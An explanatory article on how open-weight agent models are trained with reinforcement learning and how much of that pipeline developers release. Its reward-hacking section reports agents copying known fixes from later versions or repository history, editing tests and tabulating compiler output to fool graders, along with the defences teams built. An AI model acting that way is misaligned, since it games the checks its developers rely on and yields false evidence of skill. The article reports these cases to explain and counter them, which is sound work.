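# Open-weight agent models: whether released weights let outsiders retrain agentic behaviour

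## What is the difference between open weights and open training?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. In open training, the developer also publishes the data, code, practice tasks and settings used to produce the weights. Many developers publish the weights but withhold most of the rest. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to do with the model, but it matters a good deal for models that act as agents.

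A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the harness, gives it a prompt, tools and some memory, runs the actions it writes, and feeds back the results so it can choose the next action. An agent fixing a bug might read some files, run the tests, edit a line and run the tests again, repeating this dozens of times. One complete attempt, with every action and tool result, is a rollout.

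Developers make such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. The result, the base checkpoint, holds a lot of knowledge but does not follow instructions reliably. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on examples of the desired output, which for an agent are usually recorded rollouts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, and training makes it more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored well, as the next section explains. People usually call the final, post-trained checkpoint "the model".

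*Kimi K2*, a paper by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI about its own agent model, describes pretraining as the foundation that makes exploration in reinforcement learning tractable, and post-training as the stage where a model learns from its own interactions and can go beyond human data. If that is right, much of an agent's skill comes from practice tasks and graders that do not come with the weights.

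### What a developer could publish

Nine kinds of artefact bear on an outsider's chances of retraining an agent.

- The post-trained checkpoint lets an outsider run the model on their own machines, keep one version for as long as they like, examine its internal activity and train it further. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), an essay from the body that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, adds a commercial point: users can choose who hosts the model, and can fine-tune it while keeping control of their own data.
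- With the base checkpoint, an outsider can start post-training afresh, from a model that does not yet have the developer's refusals, style and habits of tool use. Comparing the two checkpoints also shows what post-training changed.
- Inference code runs the weights the way the developer ran them. It fixes details such as the format of a tool call, which outsiders must otherwise reconstruct, and a small mismatch can make a capable agent look clumsy. A published harness does the same for the loop of actions around the model.
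- Training code shows how the developer updated the weights: the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights), the settings, and the way the work spreads over many chips. An outsider can then apply the developer's method to other data without guessing at it.
- Pretraining data opens up questions about where the model's knowledge came from, and makes it possible to leave something out and train again. The same OSI essay describes a study of Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), in which researchers injected new information into the training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. They needed the full dataset and the intermediate checkpoints to do so.
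- SFT trajectories are the recorded rollouts that the developer gave the agent to imitate. An outsider can remove the ones that teach a bad habit, add others and repeat the stage, or use them on a different model. But a recording is fixed. It cannot show what would have happened had the agent typed a different command at step twelve.
- Environments with verifiers remove that limit. An environment is a practice setting with a task, a starting state and tools, and its verifier decides whether, or how well, the agent did the task. Here an agent can try actions that nobody recorded and get a score for them, which is what RL requires. An outsider can also read the verifier and look for flaws that would reward cheating, a problem known as reward hacking.
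- Sandbox software makes it practical to run thousands of attempts at once. A sandbox is an isolated computer in which the agent's actions run, and which the software can reset afterwards. Someone with environments but no such machinery can test an agent on them, but will struggle to produce enough rollouts to train one.
- Training logs record how scores, errors and crashes developed over the run. They help an outsider to tell whether a reproduction is on course and, together with checkpoints from along the way, to find when a behaviour first appeared.

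Developers do not release these layers in a fixed order. One may publish environments and RL code but no pretraining data, and another may do the reverse, so readers learn little from the word "open" unless they know which layer it describes. Full releases exist. In 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, singled out Olmo 3 because, unlike most open-weight models, it came with its training data, training process and checkpoints.

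### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source AI Definition is the best-known answer to how much of this a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) released it in October 2024, and InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024) reports that it took two years to develop. The definition carries over four freedoms from free software: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes.

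Those freedoms mean little without access to the right materials, so the Open Source Initiative makes them depend on having "the preferred form to make modifications". For a machine-learning system that form has three parts:

- Data information has to be detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It includes a complete description of all the training data, covering its origin, selection, labelling and filtering, and says where to get any data that is public or for sale.
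- Code means the complete source code for training and running the system, under licences that the OSI has approved. It has to specify in full how the developer processed the data and did the training.
- Parameters means the weights and other configuration settings, under terms that the OSI has approved. Intermediate checkpoints and the final state of the optimiser appear only as examples of what this might include.

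The text says that a developer who offers only "Open Source weights" must still provide the first two parts, the data information and code used to produce those weights.

The treatment of data is a compromise. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share data they can lawfully reshare, but need only describe data they cannot share, such as medical records. The same document explains that training code gets no such exception because it is not standardised. The older definition of open-source software never required a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, because compilers are standardised.

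Version 1.0 of the Definition is still current. In early 2025, the OSI said it would release new versions "as necessary", according to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025). The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reports a first gathering to discuss the Definition's future, two years after its release. The site menu on the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026), a post of 1 December, still lists 1.0.

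The Definition never mentions reinforcement learning, rewards or verifiers. The word "environments" occurs once, in a general description of AI systems, where it means the surroundings that a system's outputs can influence. The drafters were working from an older understanding of training. An early draft from the Open Source Initiative took its checklist from the Model Openness Framework, a March 2024 paper, and lists datasets, labelling and preprocessing code. Volunteers tried the Definition on a dozen models, including Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, which passed, and Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, which failed. None of these was mainly an agent, so the trial did not help fill the gap.

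The wording still covers a verifier that is a program. Such a verifier runs inside the training loop and determines which attempts become more likely, so a full specification of how the training was done must include it. It counts as code, and sandbox software probably does too. Task descriptions and starting files look more like data. The distinction matters because a developer must publish code in full but may merely describe data that it cannot share. A company whose environments contain customers' records or another firm's licensed software could therefore publish a description of them and claim to comply. A verifier that is itself a language model, with its own weights, does not fit well under any heading, and neither does an environment that depends on a live website.

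The Definition is better read as covering environments, because a skilled person could not build an equivalent agent without knowing what the agent practised on and how it was graded. The OSI's reason for requiring training code supports this reading. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* reports the OSI's view that training is where the innovation is taking place, and for agents much of that innovation lies in the tasks and graders. But this reading relies on the Definition's purpose, and a developer who wanted to keep its environments private could argue that the text allows it.

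### How the European index scores Kimi K2

The OSI's test is all or nothing, whereas the European Open Source AI Index grades each model as open, partial or closed on a list of criteria. The index's *Main database of generative AI systems* sets out what earns each grade. A small team of academics and volunteers maintains the non-profit index at Radboud University in the Netherlands.

Kimi K2 is a good test case. Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then trained it further using large-scale synthetic agent data and reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2* entry, from December 2025, lists Kimi K2 Base as the base model and Kimi K2 Thinking as the finished one. The right-hand column below shows the result of applying the index's published rule to the evidence in that entry, with an empty field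 taken as a sign of "closed".

| Criterion | Evidence in the entry | Grade under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Base model data | None | Closed |
| End model data | None | Closed |
| Base model weights | Link to the download | Open |
| End model weights | Link to the download | Open |
| Training code | Some parts, such as the optimiser, but not the entire pipeline | Partial |
| Code documentation | None | Closed |
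| Hardware architecture | Link to the code repository | Partial or open |
| Preprint | Link to a technical report | Partial or open |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None | Closed |
| Model card | Link to the card | Partial or open |
| Datasheet | None | Closed |
| Software package | None | Closed |
| API (access over the internet) | Moonshot's official service | Partial |
| Licences | Modified MIT licence | Closed, on a strict reading |

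A project can get a "partial" licence grade only if it releases at least some parts under an OSI-approved licence. Discussing the later Kimi K3, Tech Policy Press' *Open washing is everywhere in AI* describes "Modified MIT" as a permissive licence with added conditions that the OSI has not approved.

Kimi K2 has open weights and closed data, and its record on the components in between is mixed. Its January 2026 successor, Kimi K2.5, gave outsiders less to work with. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) entry records no base weights and a code repository with no code in it. In the Index's August 2026 list, which appears to run from most to least open, Kimi K2.5 is 82nd of 123. K2 from the LLM360 project, a different model with a similar name, is 13th, and the Index's *K2* entry links to its training code and to data for both the base and the finished model.

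The index has no criterion for environments, verifiers or sandboxes, which matter for retraining agents and have to fit under "end model data" or "training code". Moonshot received a "partial" for training code after publishing an optimiser. A developer that published ten thousand graded environments but held back its pretraining code would receive the same "partial", though its release would be far more useful to someone teaching an agent a new skill. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0*, a rival scheme in draft, comes a little closer to filling this gap by setting separate thresholds for pretraining and post-training data.

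### Are weights a compiled program?

A dispute about whether weights count as a model's source underlies the scoring. Both sides take their test from the older definition of open-source software, under which the source is the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. They disagree about what that form is for a model.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares an open-weight release to a cake without its recipe. The argument on this side runs roughly as follows:

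1. Weights come out of a process that runs on data and code, much as a compiled program comes out of a compiler that runs on source code. In both cases people can use the product but can hardly read it.
2. Some modifications require changing the inputs and running the process again. Marcus gives the examples of deleting everything from Reddit to see whether a safer model results, and of filtering out common law before training a model on legal reasoning.
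3. Developers themselves work this way when they build a new version: they change the data and the code, then train.
4. So weights alone are like a compiled program, which users can run and patch but cannot rebuild.

The opposing argument accepts the test and draws the other conclusion:

1. Someone who wants to change a finished model starts from its weights and trains them further. Nobody edits a model by pretraining it again, which costs vastly more and produces a different model.
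2. The developer has no handier form of the finished model to edit, and fine-tunes from the same checkpoint.
3. So anyone with the weights, a permissive licence and some code for fine-tuning is as well placed to modify the model as its developer.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) takes an awkward position between the two. In its FAQ, it rejects the idea that training data is source code and says that practitioners do not necessarily use the data when they modify a trained model, which concedes much of the second argument. Yet the OSI still requires training code and data information, and its page on open weights says that weights limit outside contributions to "superficial fine-tuning". Marcus also accepts that outsiders can post-train a released model, and likens it to retraining an adult stray dog.

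The disagreement is partly about money. Compiling a program costs almost nothing, so it is easy to say what a programmer would prefer. Pretraining a large model is very expensive, so a developer who would rebuild from scratch if it were free will fine-tune instead. The disagreement is also about the size of the change, since developers fine-tune for small changes and train again for large ones. Neither argument therefore holds in general, and it is more useful to test both on particular modifications.

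For changing a model's tone, the weights are the preferred form for modification, and comparing them to a compiled program is misleading. A company that wants a downloaded model to write in short, formal sentences can have its staff write a few hundred answers in that style and run SFT on them. It might use LoRA, which saves compute and memory by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Anyone can judge the result by reading it. The company doesn't need the pretraining data, the environments or the logs, and the developer would change the tone in much the same way.

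Now suppose the company wants the agent to carry out hundred-step tasks in its in-house stock-control program, which the model was not trained on. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any error ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. That is about 37% when each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 90% at 99.9%. Real agents can do better than this by noticing and undoing mistakes, so the agent has to learn recovery as well as the right commands. Recordings of experts teach little about recovery because experts rarely make mistakes. The obvious remedy is to let the agent practise, which requires a resettable copy of the program, a supply of tasks, a verifier that checks the final stock records, many sandboxes, and RL code that can handle very long rollouts.

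Each side is partly right in this case. The company would certainly start from the released weights, since pretraining again would be absurd. The developer's original environments would not teach the agent to use this stock-control program, because none of them includes it, so the demand for the original model's "source code" is beside the point. But the outsider is not as well placed as the developer, as the other side claims. The developer would write one new environment, add it to thousands of existing ones and train on the infrastructure it already has. The company must first build or borrow that infrastructure. It also lacks the old environments, which the developer could mix into the new training to preserve the agent's other skills. The release therefore mainly lacks training infrastructure and environments, a gap that the comparison between source code and compiled programs does not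 capture.

### Three meanings of "retrain"

People use "retrain" for at least three different undertakings, and whether released weights suffice depends on which one they mean.

*Adjusting* a model means changing how it uses abilities it already has: its tone, output format, readiness to refuse, or preference for one familiar tool over another. This requires the post-trained checkpoint, some examples and ordinary fine-tuning code. The adjustment has worked if the outputs change as intended and the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same.

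*Extending* a model's agentic skill means making it succeed at long tasks that it previously failed, including tasks not used in training. An outsider can start from the released weights, but also needs good trajectories or, more often for long tasks, environments with verifiers, sandboxes and RL code. These don't have to come from the model's developer. Any open environments will help if they resemble the target tasks, so one developer's release of training infrastructure can make another developer's weights more useful.

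To *reproduce* the original training means repeating the developer's steps from the data, or at least from the base checkpoint, to get a comparable model. Only reproduction requires nearly all of the developer's own materials, along with the computing power to use them. The OSI's Definition is meant to make reproduction possible, but not to guarantee an exact copy. The OSI says training is hard to replicate reliably even for the people who built the system, so a successful reproduction has similar abilities and behaviour, but its weights will almost certainly differ from the original's.

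## How is a model trained to act as an agent?

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training process uses the scores to update the model, which then attempts more tasks. Coding suits this method because a computer can run and test the finished program, so a coding task is the easiest example to follow.

### From a bug report to new weights

In an old version of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, clearing a chart could bring back axis ticks and labels that the user had hidden. The maintainers later fixed the bug. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the LLM-Core team at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its own agent models, gives this bug as one example of a repair task. Such a task goes through the loop in six steps.

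1. A program rewinds the repository, which holds the project's code and its history, to the version just before the fix. The bug report becomes the agent's instructions, and the tests for the fix become the verifier. The agent does not see these tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of cheating by coding models, describes this mining of public repositories as the usual way to build such environments.
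2. A sandbox starts, with the old version of Matplotlib inside. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, timed 3,699 training attempts by a coding agent. This step took 22 seconds on average, though the slowest 1% took more than four and a half minutes.
3. The harness passes the bug report to the model, along with tools for searching, editing and running code. The training system launches a group of attempts, each in its own sandbox; Xiaomi uses groups of 16. All of them start from the same prompt, but the model picks each token partly at random, so the attempts soon differ. In the timings by Du and colleagues, the agent's own work took 14 minutes of an average attempt of 15.
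4. When the agent stops, the hidden tests run on its version of the code. An attempt that passes them all gets a reward of 1, and any other attempt gets 0.
5. The trainer, which is the software that updates the weights, compares the rewards within the group. It makes the model more likely to act as it did in the attempts that passed, and does this for many tasks at once.
6. The trainer sends the new weights to the machines that generate attempts, and the next round begins. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this at every training step and sends only compressed differences, according to *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (2026), a summary of three companies' reports.

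In practice the steps overlap, because some attempts take far longer than others. In one batch-by-batch workload that Du and colleagues measured, the slowest tenth of the attempts used a quarter of the total working time. The system stalled 31 times between batches, for a median of 39 minutes, while it waited for unfinished attempts. Once a batch is full, Xiaomi's software pauses the unfinished attempts, updates the weights without waiting for them, and then resumes them with the new version of the model. A long attempt can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model, and the training objective has to account for this.

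### The training objective

Xiaomi uses a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. The loss, a number that training tries to lower, is:

L(θ) = −E [ (1 / Σᵢ |oᵢ|) · Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ · Mᵢₜ · Aᵢ · log π_θ(oᵢₜ | q, oᵢ,<ₜ) ]

- θ stands for the weights, and L(θ) for the loss that they produce.
- *q* is the prompt for one task. The training system draws it from a pool of datasets that covers several domains, such as coding and cybersecurity.
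- *o*₁ to *o*_G are the attempts at that task, and *G* is their number, here 16. The sum over *i* runs through these attempts.
- oᵢₜ is token number *t* of attempt *i*, and oᵢ,<ₜ is everything that comes before it in the attempt. |oᵢ| is the length of the attempt in tokens, and the sum over *t* runs from the first token to the last.
- E is the average over tasks and over the attempts that the model makes at them. The attempts come from the rollout policy, μ, which is the model with the somewhat older weights that the generating machines were using at the time.
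- π_θ(oᵢₜ | q, oᵢ,<ₜ) is the probability that the current weights give to that token, after that prompt and those earlier tokens.
- rᵢₜ is the importance ratio: the token's probability under the current weights, divided by its probability under μ when the model generated it. It corrects for the age of the attempt. The software treats it as a fixed number when working out the update.
- Mᵢₜ is a mask. It is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a token whose ratio has left a permitted range, which Xiaomi set at 0.2 to 5 to begin with and then adjusted during the run.
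- Aᵢ is the advantage: how much better attempt *i* did than the group as a whole.

Lowering this loss makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The loss counts only tokens that the model wrote, so the model does not learn to write the bug report or the tools' output, though both influence what it does next. Dividing by the combined length of the group's attempts gives each task the same weight in the batch, however long the attempts are. Xiaomi chose this to stop the attempts from getting longer too quickly.

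Every token in an attempt generally gets the same advantage, even though attempts in Xiaomi's run averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. A search that located the bug therefore gets the same credit as a pointless detour just before it. The method works only because, over many groups, useful moves appear more often in attempts that pass. Xiaomi makes an exception for malformed tool calls, which get no credit in a successful attempt and are penalized more heavily than the other steps in a failed one.

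### Sixteen attempts at one task

In its basic form, the advantage is an attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at the Matplotlib bug pass. The average reward is 4/16 = 0.25, so each pass gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The table gives other cases. Its last column adds up the absolute values of all 16 advantages, as a rough measure of how much signal the group provides.

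| Passes out of 16 | Average reward | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Total signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | +0.94 | −0.06 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 8 |
| 15 | 0.94 | +0.06 | −0.94 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and so is every term of the loss. At the attempt lengths in Xiaomi's run, the model then generates about two million tokens without learning anything from them. Some developers, including Du and colleagues, also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, but this does not help when all the rewards are equal.

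The chance that all 16 attempts at a task end the same way depends on how hard the task is for the model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, that chance is *p*¹⁶ + (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which is about 1% for a task the model solves a quarter of the time and 85% for one it solves once in a hundred tries.

Developers therefore select tasks by difficulty. Moonshot tested maths and logic problems on the model after SFT and kept only those of moderate difficulty, according to its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Xiaomi's software discards groups of attempts that all passed or all failed. Du and colleagues compared training with and without selection. They first had a screening model try each task in a large pool four times. It never solved 72.7% of the tasks, and it solved 13.4% every time. When they trained an agent on 951 tasks chosen at random from the whole pool, it ended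 at the level where it started. The agent improved when they instead used 951 tasks that the screening model had solved one, two or three times out of four, and it then solved 67.1% of held-out tasks on average.

Even a well-chosen set of tasks becomes less useful as an agent trains on it. Du and colleagues also made three passes through a selected set of 2,699 tasks, with a group of eight attempts at each task. Under one harness, the share of groups that gave no training signal rose from 44.7% to 51.4%, because the agent was solving more of the tasks on every attempt.

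An outsider who has the weights but no tasks of suitable difficulty therefore cannot train the model further, at least by this method. Someone who downloads a strong agent and runs it on an old public collection of easy bugs will mostly get groups in which all 16 attempts pass. Stronger agents need harder tasks, which the outsider has to find or build.

A finer score helps with easy tasks. For some tasks with a high pass rate, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by two marks from a grader model, one for the quality of the code and one for how the agent worked. Sixteen passing attempts can then earn different rewards, but sixteen failing attempts all still earn zero because a failed test counts as zero.

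### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 run

Xiaomi has published unusually detailed figures for a full-size run. It livestreamed the training in September 2026 (TechNode, *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs*, 2026) and published its own account in October. The two models it trained both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSWE, the benchmark in the table, consists of long software development tasks.

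| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.02 trillion | 310 billion |
| Parameters in use for each token | 42 billion | 15 billion |
| Cost of RL | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| DeepSWE score before RL | 58.4 | 48.7 |
| DeepSWE score after RL | 72.6 | 65.7 |

Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts totalling 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. The 30 steps in Xiaomi's published timeline therefore used about 750,000 attempts and roughly 80 to 110 billion tokens, well under 1% of the 30 trillion tokens on which Xiaomi pretrained the Pro model. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, and the rest covered visual design, general tool use, cybersecurity and following long contexts.

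For the Pro model, generating the attempts took 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights 43.5% and grading 12.7%. More than half of the cost therefore came from generating and grading attempts, which SFT on a fixed set of recordings does not involve. The three shares add up to 100%, so the total appears to exclude the cost of building the tasks.

Grading takes a noticeable share because Xiaomi does more than run tests. For most coding tasks, a grader model reads all the attempts in a group together and ranks those that passed, using criteria such as how well the patch avoids side effects and unnecessary changes. The software then moves some of the positive advantage from the worse passes to the better ones. In the group with four passes at +0.75 each, if the ranking halves the weight of two passes, rescaling to keep the total at 3 gives the better two +1.0 each and the other two +0.5 each.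 The 12 failures stay at −0.25.

Xiaomi tested this in a smaller, coding-only run with the Flash model. Without the grader, attempts grew rapidly longer until many hit the length limit, and it became hard to keep improving the pass rate. The agents also learned habits that help a patch pass tests but make the code worse, such as suppressing error messages, loosening input checks and adding code for situations that might never arise. With the grader, attempts lengthened more slowly and the patches were smaller.

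RL raised DeepSWE scores by 14.2 points for Pro and 17.0 for Flash, and the gains do not depend on the harnesses used in training. In a separate evaluation with three harnesses that the models had not been trained with, the average pass rate rose from about 50% to 66%. Before RL, Xiaomi had trained the models on a mixture rich in recorded agent rollouts, and then briefly on SFT examples. Pro scored 58.4 after this training, whereas the finished Pro model of the previous generation, MiMo-V2.5, scores 19.0. Most of the improvement between the two generations thus came before RL.

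The run also broke down repeatedly. Memory errors on the chips interrupted training for both models. Xiaomi had to restart Pro after step 14, when the grader lost its network connection, and Flash after a crash in the cluster that ran the cybersecurity tasks. At one point a single chip received over 30 times the average load of tokens and ran out of memory. In a trial run that let training change the router, the share of nearly idle experts rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps, so Xiaomi froze the router for the main run. Mismatches between the training software and the software that generates attempts also caused problems, which a later section covers.

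### Building tasks and graders

Many of Xiaomi's coding tasks begin as pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes for a project's maintainers to review. If a pull request links to a clear bug report, that report becomes the task. Otherwise, a language model writes a report based on the fix, instructed to omit details that would reveal the solution. Xiaomi's employees contribute requests from their daily work, and other tasks come from detailed specifications, existing codebase features, public datasets and commercial vendors. Moonshot also builds software tasks from GitHub and runs them on a system that, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, supports more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

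A repair task needs two sets of tests. The first must fail on the old code and pass after the real fix, which shows that it detects the bug. The second must pass both before and after the fix, so that an agent isn't rewarded for repairing one feature by breaking another. Xiaomi runs these checks eight times and removes tasks whose results vary, because a test that fails at random would make the reward random too.

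Tests can give the same result every time and still be wrong, so Xiaomi audits them too. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then reads the task, the tests, the real fix and all four attempts, works out what a correct solution requires, and judges each attempt. If the auditor rejects an attempt that passed, the tests may be too lax. If it accepts an attempt that failed, the tests may check for something the task never mentioned.

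Errors of this sort are common in public data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) covers 873 attempts from a set used to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. Du and colleagues found that in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grading script applied the real fix itself, so the score did not depend on the agent's work. Of 36,884 candidate tasks, they kept 2,699, or about 7%, after checking for faults and selecting by difficulty.

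A broken task also looks much like a hard one, because both produce groups with no passes. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers used language models to judge whether a group had failed because the task was truly hard, the task was vague, the environment was broken or the grading was faulty. Without such a check, selecting tasks by difficulty can throw out good hard tasks along with the broken ones.

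Office work rarely comes with ready-made tests, and live online services are poorly suited to training because they limit how often a program may call them and are hard to reset. Xiaomi instead uses mocks, which are local imitations of programs that reproduce their operations, output and error messages. Agents write the mocks, then fill each imaginary workplace with files and database records according to a shared plan. A reviewing agent checks that names, figures and dates agree across files.

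A checklist of yes-or-no items is used to grade the result. Code checks definite facts, such as a value in a database, and a language model judges open-ended content. Some items check that the agent left unrelated files alone. Xiaomi's team tests the checklist by having models of different abilities attempt the tasks and by writing fake solutions that look right but do not do the job.

The best form of verifier depends on the task. In Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks, the agent has to make a program crash by triggering a specific known flaw. The verifier compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original crash report, which takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Xiaomi decided against using a language model as judge because the model's verdict on the same attempt changed from run to run. It also decided against the common method of checking that the attempt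 crashes the old program but not the repaired one, because that method rejects correct attempts when the repair is incomplete.

### Reward hacking

Every later version of Matplotlib contains the real fix for the bug, so an agent can look it up. In one attempt that Xiaomi recorded, the agent downloaded the latest Matplotlib and opened the relevant file to reconstruct the fix. A patch made this way can pass every test even though the agent has not worked out how to repair anything. This is reward hacking, and the flaw it exploits can be anywhere in the environment, not only in the verifier.

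Xiaomi's other examples show the same idea in different Python projects. For a bug in the testing tool pytest, the agent installed a newer release and read its code. For Astropy, an astronomy library, it fetched a source file from GitHub. For a task from the web framework Django, it read the change history attached to the original bug report. For the documentation tool Sphinx, it listed the available versions to find one that would contain the fix.

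The objective encourages such behaviour most strongly on hard tasks, so a leak does the most damage where the model has the most to learn. If 15 honest attempts fail and the sixteenth copies the fix, the copy gets an advantage of +0.94 and each honest attempt gets −0.06. The update then makes every step of the copying more likely, as it would for a real repair, because the reward does not depend on how the agent arrived at its patch.

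Agents can also tamper with the grading. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training software-engineering agents, treats this as a separate problem from leaked solutions. Hiding the solution does not stop an agent from editing the tests, so each problem needs its own defence. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found agents reading the repository's history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5% and editing test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%.

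Fixes leak through the repository's history because people usually build these environments by copying the whole repository and then resetting its files to the old version. Unless they also remove the later history, an agent can display the fix with a single command. Removing that history may not be enough. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents on mixed tasks, one agent found an intact copy of the missing code in a folder left over from building the project and copied it into place.

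A model can also hack rewards that are not based on test results. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to split large jobs among several copies of a model, called subagents. To encourage this, it gave the model a small reward for creating them. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that such a reward can lead the model to create many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot added a second reward for subtasks that the subagents finished, and reduced both to zero over the course of training.

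*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of cleaning up training environments. It describes how a team at the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, including both their own and other developers'. During the run, the team merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories. In 60 of the environments, some form of the reference answer reached the model, most often through feedback or error messages.

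Some of the hacks took considerable effort. One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The sandbox contained a standard compiler, gcc, because the task needed some of its functions. An agent ran gcc on all the visible test programs and stored the results in a table. As a defence, the environment renamed variables and changed the spacing in those programs before grading, but the agent looked them up in a way that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. In another task, to write an interpreter for WebAssembly code, printing the word "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score.

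Closing one leak often led agents to hack the tasks another way. Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from the OpenSWE tasks, but one audit then found that agents had fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others 0.05. Some tasks need to download packages, so the team could not always cut off the network and instead built a filter that allows or blocks individual addresses. Even with the filter, package registries can carry later versions of the project that the agent is supposed to repair.

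Xiaomi therefore uses overlapping defences. Before training, its team deletes later history, build leftovers and caches that could reveal a solution, and blocks access to outside copies of the fix. It then runs a "hack agent" in the environments to look for remaining ways to cheat. The agent found many that the team had not seen in training, and each round of repairs exposed more, so the team repeated the process until the agent found none. During training, the grader model sets the reward for a confirmed hack to zero before the software computes the advantages. In the example with one copied fix, all 16 attempts then count as failures, so the group provides no training signal.

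With these measures, Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run. That figure counts only the hacks that its monitoring detected. Zarov and colleagues later used the coding tasks that Xiaomi had released and found the finished implementation still on the main branch of the repository in 519 of 2,698 tasks, almost a fifth. This shows that leaks can survive even when a team has searched for them at length, but not that the run itself was compromised, because the released tasks may differ from the versions that Xiaomi trained on.

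Undetected hacks in a flawed environment waste computing time, and they can damage a model's general conduct as well as its coding. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to hack rewards in coding environments also behaved badly elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging work.

Reading an environment's code before training catches only some of its flaws. Zarov and colleagues had audited their environments before the run, but they discovered many types of leak only in the rollouts, as the agent got better at finding them. They kept auditing every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. Anyone who trains an agent on new environments should expect to keep auditing them as the agent improves.

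## What do developers publish, and why do they keep the rest?

An outsider needs tasks, graders, sandboxes and RL code, as well as weights, to run the training loop from the previous section. Developers vary widely in which of these they publish, and those with the strongest open models mostly keep their tasks and graders private.

The table compares eight releases from 2025 and 2026. Besides the Kimi and MiMo models, it covers Ergo, Amazon's first open-weight model; Occamy-1.0, an agent for office work from the Accio Team; and Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano, for which Ai2 and NVIDIA opened most of the training pipeline. A dash means that accounts of the release do not list that layer. This does not prove that the developer withheld it.

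| Release | Base checkpoint | Post-trained checkpoint | RL code | Sandbox software | Environments and verifiers | SFT trajectories | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes, mostly single-answer tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Part | Part | – |
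| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Occamy-1.0 (2026) | Started from a Qwen model | Yes | Yes | Connections to sandboxes | Some training data, type unspecified | Some training data, type unspecified | – |
| MiMo-V2.6 (October 2026) | Started from a Qwen model | A 9B distilled model | Yes | – | About 7,000 tasks | – | Yes |
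| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |

None of these releases combines a very large model with the environments it was trained in. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, was released without tasks, while the releases that include tasks come with models of about 7 to 35 billion parameters.

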